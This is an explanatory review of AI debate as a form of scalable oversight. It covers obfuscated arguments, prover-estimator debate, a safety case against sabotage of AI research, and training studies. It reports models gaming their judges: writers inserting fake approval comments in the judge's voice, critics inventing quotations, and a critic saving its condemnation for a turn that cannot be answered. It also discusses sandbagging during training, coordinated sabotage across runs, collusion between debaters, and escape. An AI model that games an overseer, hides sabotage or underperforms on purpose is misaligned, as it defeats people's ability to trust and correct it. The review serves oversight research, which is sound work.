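### What an opponent can expose

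The best reason to expect debate to withstand a skilled liar is that the liar's opponent gains by giving the judge the key evidence. Consultancy has no opponent, and in 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined, the judge had failed to get that evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

An opponent can also reduce a large dispute to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long change to a computer program. The reviewing expert claims one function returns the wrong value. The expert who wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a software library. The code's author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge now has to check only the version number.

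This is a recursive debate, in which the experts repeatedly divide a claim into smaller ones and pursue only one each time. It lets a judge decide questions about work too long to read. But the reviewer must know which function is faulty, and the method fails when no expert can find the fault.

### Flaws that neither expert can find

Beth Barnes described this failure in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest expert divides an easy question into hard ones. The honest expert then knows the argument has a flaw but can't find it. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

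Their example is a dispute over whether a very large number is prime. Suppose it is the product of two large primes. Both experts know from a fast method, the Miller–Rabin test, that the number is not prime, but there is no known fast method for finding its factors. The dishonest expert claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of those ten claims is false, but neither expert knows which.

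The honest expert has to dispute one range. If only one contains a factor, a guess is right one time in ten. The dishonest expert then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and the honest expert guesses again. After three divisions, the chance that the honest expert's chosen range contains a factor is one in 1,000. Eventually the judge tests a single number, finds that it is not a factor, and rules for the dishonest expert.

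A judge who understood the Miller–Rabin test could trust it, but many difficult questions have no comparable test. The judge also cannot reject every argument in which nobody has found a flaw, because that would mean rejecting correct arguments too.

A high score on QuALITY is weak evidence that judges can handle obfuscated arguments, because experimenters choose questions that careful readers can settle. Buhl and colleagues note that most debate experiments have used QuALITY and simple protocols with little recursion. They consider it an open question whether obfuscated arguments would appear as the theory predicts.

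One earlier protocol avoids the problem by making the experts write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the computer program, this would mean explaining every part of the code in advance. The judge would not have to read all of it, but the experts would have to do most of the work that recursion lets them skip.

### Replacing refutation with an estimate

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose instead, the experts have different jobs. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and predicts whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can check. The prover gains when its prediction is right and loses when it is wrong, and the estimator loses whatever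 the prover gains.

A simplified version of the prime-number example, with one round of division, shows how this removes the benefit of obfuscation. The estimator knows that one of the ten ranges contains a factor but not which, so it gives each claim of "no factor here" a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If the range contains no factor, the prover gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it does contain one, the prover loses 0.9. Because the prover does not know where the factor is either, its expected gain is

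0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Given that one of the ten smaller claims must be false, the estimator can still label the original claim false without having to identify which one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever the prover does, some estimator can hold the prover's average payoff close to a limit that depends on how often the prover's original answers are right. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but only by a bounded amount. They also prove that an honest prover can get a payoff of at least a known amount if it can answer all the smaller claims correctly and its argument is stable. A developer could therefore check whether training had worked by comparing the prover's average payoff with that amount, without labels for the original questions.

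An argument is stable if small errors in its parts rarely change the conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority verdict holds unless a quarter of those studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps fails if any step does. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two fail together, the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

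The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This protects the judge but reduces the number of questions debate can answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious anyway of an argument that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements. An early version of their paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which three of them later found and corrected.

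The proof leaves two practical difficulties. The bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each division. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The payoff guaranteed to an honest prover also shrinks with every level of division. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, it is 1/4,096 of the largest reward available in a single round, so an experimenter might need very many debates to detect it.

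The result also concerns average accuracy over questions. Under its assumptions, a prover at equilibrium answers nearly all questions correctly, but its remaining mistakes could still be on the questions where errors do the most harm.

### Questions without known answers

An experimenter can only compute judge accuracy on questions with known answers, but debate is meant to help with questions that lack them. Suppose 60% of the questions people bring to a system resemble the labelled ones, and the judge is right on 95% of those. If the judge's accuracy on the other 40% is unknown, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. Testing more labelled questions would not narrow that range much.

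The unlabelled questions may differ from the labelled ones in ways that favour a dishonest expert. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing people's verdicts with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, but warn that the results may not carry over to subjects where nobody can verify the answer. Some true claims are hard to defend step by step. For example, an experienced researcher may rightly judge a project unpromising without being able to prove it, and an expert arguing the opposite could then be more convincing.

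A false conclusion can also go undetected in a step-by-step argument. Buhl and colleagues describe an expert who uses the same term with different meanings in different parts of an argument. Each part may be true by itself, so a judge who sees only one part would approve it and miss the inconsistency. Cross-examination might prevent this by letting an opponent compare the expert's answers, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

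Real users also ask ambiguous questions. Michael and colleagues suggest that experts may need to ask about the user's situation before choosing an answer. An adversarial expert could also use this exchange to persuade the user to accept a misleading version of the question. As judge, the user might then answer that version correctly and still act against their own interests. A dataset with fixed questions cannot measure this risk.

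### A safety case that tolerates some mistakes

If some mistakes are unavoidable, a developer can try to limit the harm they do. Buhl and colleagues explore this idea in a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. They imagine a company that uses an AI agent to do AI research in an offline data centre. The agent might work for 12 hours and return a report like a scientific paper, and the company then resets the data centre. They mainly consider the danger that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

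The safety case makes four claims, each with its own assumptions.

| Claim | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game well | The model has not avoided strategies that would have earned more reward |
| A model that plays well makes few mistakes | Human judgements are reliable enough, obfuscated arguments do not win, and the relevant arguments are stable |
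| Mistakes do not become more common during use | Debates continue to assess the model's work, and developers regularly retrain it |
| The remaining mistakes cannot cause unacceptable harm | Serious harm requires many bad actions, and separate runs cannot coordinate |

Buhl and colleagues consider a model that acts badly only where the judge can't catch it, like the expert who lies on exactly 50 questions, and assume that each remaining mistake has the worst possible effect. Safety then depends on how many bad actions a disaster would require. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 0.2% are bad, the expected number of bad actions is two. Sabotage that required 20 would be unlikely if the mistakes were spread evenly.

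An adversarial model might not spread its bad actions evenly across runs. Over 100 runs of 1,000 actions each, an average error rate of 0.2% allows 200 bad actions. The model could behave perfectly in 90 runs and take 20 bad actions in each of the other ten. Buhl and colleagues require runs to be isolated from one another, but acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. A developer would therefore need evidence about the number of bad actions in a single run as well as the long-term average.

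The company would also hold several debates about each finished report and use the report only if the judge approved it in every debate. If the judge had an independent 10% chance of missing a false result in each debate, the judge would miss it in all of three debates 0.1% of the time. But if the judge never noticed a particular kind of flaw, more debates would not help.

Judge accuracy could support the safety case's assumption about human judgement, but only if few of the judge's errors are systematic. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques", largely because nobody can yet show that a model has not deliberately underperformed during training.

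*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more generally. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards. Safety cases for AI have tended to justify a system after it has been developed. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it covers training and use as well as the decision to deploy.

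It also applies only when the stakes are low, meaning that the company can correct the model before a series of bad decisions causes serious harm. If the worst decision would cost £1,000 and the company retrained the model after every 100 decisions, it could lose at most £100,000 between updates. Retraining would be too late if a single decision could cause a catastrophe.

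## Testing the judge against more persuasive and trained experts

Experimenters can't test a judge against every possible liar, but they can make the experts better at winning and measure how judge accuracy changes. Using a more capable model applies the least pressure to the judge. Selecting the most persuasive of many arguments applies more, and training the experts on the judge's verdicts applies even more.

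### Measuring persuasiveness without labels

Khan and colleagues compare experts of different strength by their win rates. An expert's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge selects its answer, averaged over both ways of assigning the sides. Because win rates depend only on the judge's selections, a developer could compute them, or train a model to increase them, on questions that nobody can answer yet.

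A win rate of 70% means more against a strong opponent than against a weak one. The Elo rating, which comes from chess, allows for this by giving each expert a single number. If two experts have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Experts with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of 64%, a lead of 200 predicts 76%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. The experimenter chooses the ratings that best predict the observed win rates. Only differences between ratings matter, so one expert's rating can be set to zero.

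Labels become necessary when the experimenter wants to know whether persuasiveness helps the truth. Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers, *E*ᶜ, and another for defending incorrect ones, *E*ᴵ. When two copies of the debater meet, the formula predicts a judge accuracy of

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ᴵ − *E*ᶜ)/400)).

If a debater's Elo rating is 200 points higher when it defends the correct answer than when it defends the incorrect one, judge accuracy should be 76%. Adding 300 points to both ratings would make the debater far more persuasive but leave accuracy at 76%. Accuracy rises only if the debater improves more at defending correct answers than at defending incorrect ones.

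Judge accuracy depends on how evenly the debaters are matched. If arguing for the correct answer is worth 100 rating points, evenly matched debaters should produce an accuracy of 64%. Accuracy should drop to 50% if the dishonest debater is 100 points stronger than its opponent, and to 36% if it is 200 points stronger. In its 2023 experiments, Anthropic found that such mismatches seriously affected accuracy. An accuracy curve from debates between copies of the same model therefore describes only evenly matched experts.

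### Twenty debaters and two ways to improve an argument

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models. Some used best-of-N selection, in which GPT-4-Turbo, which had not read the story, chose the most persuasive of several arguments. For others, a second model wrote several critiques of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised the draft. Running every pairing would have taken 190 matches, so they held a Swiss-style tournament, in which each debater met only four opponents.

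Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions, the judge tended to be more accurate with higher-rated debaters. Best-of-N selection produced more persuasive debaters than critique and revision, perhaps because recognising a good argument is easier than writing a useful critique.

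GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments and judged the debates, so the debaters might have been adapting to its preferences. To check, Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same debates. These judges were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo, but they too were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters.

The twenty debaters came from only four models, and the choice of model affected persuasiveness more than anything else, so they are not twenty independent pieces of evidence. A more capable model also understands the story better and finds better quotations, so part of the upward trend may come from general ability. An experimenter could isolate the effect of optimising for persuasiveness by comparing versions of one model that differ only in how strongly their arguments were selected for persuasiveness.

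In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because best-of-N selection improved their defence of wrong answers more than of right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models already argue well for right answers, which leaves more room for improvement in arguing for wrong ones.

Some of this decline follows from a limit on judge accuracy in assigned consultancy when the judge tends to trust the consultant. If the consultant's win rate *W* is at least 50%, judge accuracy can be at most 1.5 − *W*, which falls to 50% when the consultant always wins. Khan and colleagues included the point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy when they fitted a line to their results, which pulls the line downwards. Debate has no such ceiling because every win for one side is a loss for the other.

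### Weaker trends elsewhere

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debaters of different strength on a wider range of tasks. Stronger debaters increased judge accuracy, even for a weaker judge, but the effect was smaller than in earlier experiments, and best-of-N selection made little difference. Arnesen and colleagues describe the same results less favourably, as a trend that appeared in reading comprehension but not in other kinds of task. On either description, the evidence is weaker when the judge and the experts see the same material.

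Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found a positive trend in their experiment with school mathematics. Debaters who earned higher scores overall gained more from arguing for the truth. The same was true of experts who gave the judge a single argument and took no questions, but not of consultants whom the judge could question. The experiment included only five expert models, too few to establish the shape of any trend.

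Michael and colleagues' results are in the same direction as the tournament's. Judge accuracy was six points higher with skilled human experts than with GPT-4 in debate, and six points lower in consultancy. However, the consultancy difference is only about one standard error, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides persuasiveness.

### Optimising one side of a debate at a time

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to imitate what training might do to a debate. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the exchanges. For each question, generation alone took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500.

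With so many exchanges already scored, the researchers could calculate the effect of different amounts of selection without generating anything new. Rank the *N* solutions in a pool from worst (1) to best (*N*) in the judge's opinion. If someone draws *n* of them at random, with replacement, and keeps the best, the solution at rank *r* is the one kept with probability

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

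The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *r*, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution is selected about 18% of the time, and one from the upper half is selected more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers applied the same rule to critiques, but kept the one that most damaged the solution. This let them strengthen the writer, the critic or both.

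They measured how often the selected solution was correct. On programming problems with no critic, stronger selection made solutions more convincing to the judge but less often correct. Adding a critic that only followed a prompt removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming problems and grid puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

Making the critic stronger had no clear benefit in any of the three domains, though with only 28 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The debaters also had no private space to reason, so a critic would sometimes claim several errors and retract them before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt the critic.

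### Early attempts to train debaters

Training can change what a model writes, whereas best-of-N selection only picks from what it already writes. In 2023 experiments at Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train debaters that started as versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument about a hidden QuALITY story without seeing its opponent's. The winner's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured its answer over the other, and the loser was penalised by the same amount.

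The debaters' Elo ratings rose during training, and best-of-N selection raised them further. But judge accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' ratings. Radhakrishnan thought this probably reflected the models' limited ability and was not much evidence against debate.

Training the judge for 50 steps raised its accuracy on 500 held-out questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. Another judge, trained on the same questions but without arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had apparently learned to evaluate arguments and not just to recognise likely answers.

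Arnesen and colleagues found a clearer gain in their 2024 experiment. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated copies of itself. Each time one particular side was due to speak, the experimenters sampled two speeches and continued the debate from each. They scored each speech by the judge's average confidence in its side at the end of the resulting debates.

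These pairs of speeches supplied the training data for a variant of direct preference optimisation, a training method that usually records only which of two outputs is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches earn *r*₀ and *r*₁, the model learns to prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(*r*₀ − *r*₁))),

where γ was 7 for debate. A speech that earns 0.70 should thus beat one that earns 0.60 about 67% of the time. A near tie teaches the model little, and a large difference teaches it a lot. Two passes of this procedure used 1,252 questions and 7,512 pairs of speeches each.

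The debater's win rate against the other saved versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four points, although nobody had rewarded the debater for making the judge more accurate. The reported p-value is below one in a million, which deserves some caution. Four points is about 17 of the 433 test questions. Even if the judge had improved on those 17 and got worse on none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about one in 65,000. The published test must therefore use more than one yes-or-no result per question, and results on the same question are not independent.

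Training also improved the consultant, whose answer the judge accepted 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards. In single consultancy, judge accuracy did not improve with the consultant's skill. It also showed no upward trend when the judge heard consultants for both sides, either in separate sessions or in one transcript. Hearing both sides raised average accuracy, but only debate became more informative with training.

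Changes in how the debater and consultant quoted the story may explain this. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words as before. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this estimate is very uncertain, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, judge the different versions of the debater and consultant. The correlation between its win rates and the original judge's was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so some of what the consultants had learned probably worked only on the judge used in training.

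### Measuring the judge while the expert learns

During training, both the share of correct solutions and the judge's reliability change, so average accuracy can stay level while the judge gets much worse. The next table gives an invented example with 1,000 solutions at each stage.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted (*TP*) | 630 | 833 |
| Right solutions rejected (*FN*) | 70 | 17 |
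| Wrong solutions accepted (*FP*) | 60 | 120 |
| Wrong solutions rejected (*TN*) | 240 | 30 |
| Judge accuracy | 87% | 86% |
| Share of wrong solutions accepted | 20% | 80% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

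The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong. In the example it falls by more than half, while accuracy barely changes. The coefficient also depends somewhat on the share of correct solutions. If the judge in the second column had kept its original acceptance rates, 90% for correct solutions and 20% for wrong ones, the coefficient would still have fallen to 0.62, so experimenters should report both rates beside it.

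### The August 2026 training study

Kenton and colleagues used this coefficient in their August 2026 study to detect reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems and kept the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the same. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone, slightly more than the model being trained could at first, but that model soon overtook it.

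In the one-turn condition, the judge read only a solution. The two-turn condition added a critique, and the three-turn condition added the solution writer's reply. Another run used the correct answers as the reward, to estimate how well the model could do with perfect supervision.

The Matthews correlation fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. Without a critic, the model learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or the critic, as if someone had already approved the solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

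The model's accuracy at solving held-out problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when it trained on correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge's supervision and perfect supervision. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Accuracy then declined without a critic but held up with one.

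To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. The same number of training steps therefore put less pressure on the judge in debate, which may explain some of the delay in hacking. Training the version without a critic at the lower rate would show how much.

In preliminary tests, a third turn brought no advantage with the ordinary judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, both the judge's reliability and the model's accuracy were highest with three turns and lowest with one. The weakened judge with three turns produced a model almost as accurate as the one the ordinary judge produced with two.

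The speeches were less encouraging. Facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the writer had misread the problem. The writer used capital letters in its reply and accused the critic. The extra turn seems to have drawn the judge's attention back to the mathematics, but neither expert had learned to argue honestly.

Kenton and colleagues also told some models to mislead the judge. A writer told to give wrong answers soon ignored the instruction because correct solutions received higher rewards. When the judge was weak, a critic with similar instructions kept inventing arithmetic errors that the judge believed, but the writer's solutions still improved.

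### When the critic defeats the judge

The critic can also push the judge into rejecting nearly everything. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained Qwen3-30B on mathematics problems with a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The solutions still improved, apparently because the judge, though it rejected most solutions, was more likely to accept a good one than a bad one.

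When the critic had two turns, it learned from the judge's verdicts to agree with the solution in the first and condemn it in the second, when the writer could no longer reply. This is the danger of ending with a round that nobody can answer. Each set-up had only one training run, so the results show that the strategy can emerge but not how often it will.

Kenton and colleagues restrained the critic by limiting each critique to between 50 and 150 words. In earlier runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. They now expect training to produce a critic that exploits the judge unless something restrains it. But a short limit also prevents a critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

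It is unclear whether the critic should train. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, an untrained critic did about as well as an optimised one, but in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, untrained critics did no better than having no critic. The results may differ because of how strongly the writer was optimised. A writer that trains for thousands of attempts has much more chance to discover what a fixed critic overlooks than one that picks the best of 20 solutions. The experiments also used different tasks and models, so this explanation needs a direct test.

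### A growing gap between judge and expert

Future judges may be much less capable than the experts. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight would work as that gap grows. They had models play four games in which an opponent tries to defeat an overseer, and fitted separate Elo ratings for the two roles. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers.

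In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were its opponents. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Engels and colleagues expected this, since the debaters work against each other. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, while on BoolQ general ability made little difference in either role. These results are less encouraging than those of Khan and colleagues, whose tournament found that better debaters made the judge more accurate, but stronger debaters still did not make the judge less accurate.

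Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate that the chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in finding deliberate flaws in code, and 9.4% in preventing an AI's escape in a role-played scenario. Success rates are lower for stronger systems.

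The 51.7% is the chance that every step succeeds, calculated from lines fitted to the ratings, rather than a judge's accuracy. Dividing the gap into more steps makes each one easier but adds more chances to fail. In one of their theoretical examples, the final system starts 300 points above the first overseer at the game, and the general gap is 500 points. Their formula then gives a 15% chance of success with one step, 18% with two and 16% with three, and more steps would lower it further.

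The estimates also assume that debaters continue to oppose each other. Two very capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and the fitted lines contain no information about whether this would happen.

### Reading an accuracy curve

A plot of judge accuracy against expert strength needs a definition of strength. The number of training steps is a poor measure when protocols use different learning rates. Elo ratings or win rates are better if they come from the same opponents and the same judge. For best-of-N selection, *N* measures the selection pressure, and plotting a separate line for each model separates that pressure from general ability.

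A rising accuracy curve means that, over the tested range, persuasion has helped the honest expert more than the dishonest one. A flat curve means that it has helped both equally or neither. If accuracy falls while win rates rise, the experts have found something that persuades the judge regardless of the truth. The curve may also rise and then fall, and sampling error can make the fall hard to detect. With 400 questions, each point has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a drop from 78% to 76% at the end could be the start of a collapse or just sampling error.

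Judge accuracy can rise along the whole curve even if the judge has a weakness. Suppose one in 500 arguments for a wrong answer contains a trick that always defeats the judge. Best-of-16 selection has about a 3% chance of finding one on any given question. Better quotations from the honest side could easily outweigh that, and accuracy would go up. With 1,000 samples the chance is 86%, and the dishonest expert would win most debates, even though the results up to best-of-16 showed no clear sign of the problem.

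Training makes this more likely, because it can reinforce a behaviour that the original model almost never produced. If an argument that flatters the judge gets slightly more reward than average, training makes flattery a little more common, then stronger, until the model writes arguments that would not have appeared in any feasible number of samples from the original. Extending the curve in a straight line assumes that nothing like this will happen.

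### A procedure for the test

The experimenter prepares experts of different strength, for example two or three models, each with no selection, best-of-4 and best-of-16. If training is possible, versions saved at different stages can serve as additional experts. The experts debate each other on one set of questions, swapping sides, and the results give each expert a rating. The experimenter then measures judge accuracy on a second set of questions, with each expert debating a copy of itself. If the questions are about stories, the second set needs different stories too, since an expert could have learned how to argue about a particular one.

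An expert that earns equally high reward on old and new questions may still have learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them did. They suggest that a model judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific.

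A second judge whose verdicts are never used to train or select the experts helps to detect such tricks. If the experts become more persuasive only to the first judge, they have probably learned its quirks. If they persuade both judges more often and both become less accurate, the judges share a weakness, which is more likely when they belong to the same model family. A small sample of human verdicts from the start and end of training would show whether people share it too.

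At every stage, the experimenter should record the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and the share of right answers it rejects. The first would have revealed the hacking that Kenton and colleagues saw without a critic, and the second would have revealed the harsh critiques that Wells and colleagues describe. The experimenter should use the same labelled questions at each stage to compare verdicts question by question. The labels must not affect the reward or the decision about when to stop, or the test will no longer resemble training on questions without known answers.

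If judge accuracy is still rising at the end of the planned range, the experimenter should continue with more samples or more training until accuracy falls or the budget runs out. The report can then give the judge's accuracy along with the greatest pressure from the experts that the judge withstood, measured in Elo points or training effort. The experiment should also include some debates in which the stronger expert argues for the wrong answer, because debates between copies of one model can't be used to measure how much extra skill an expert would need to win with the wrong answer.
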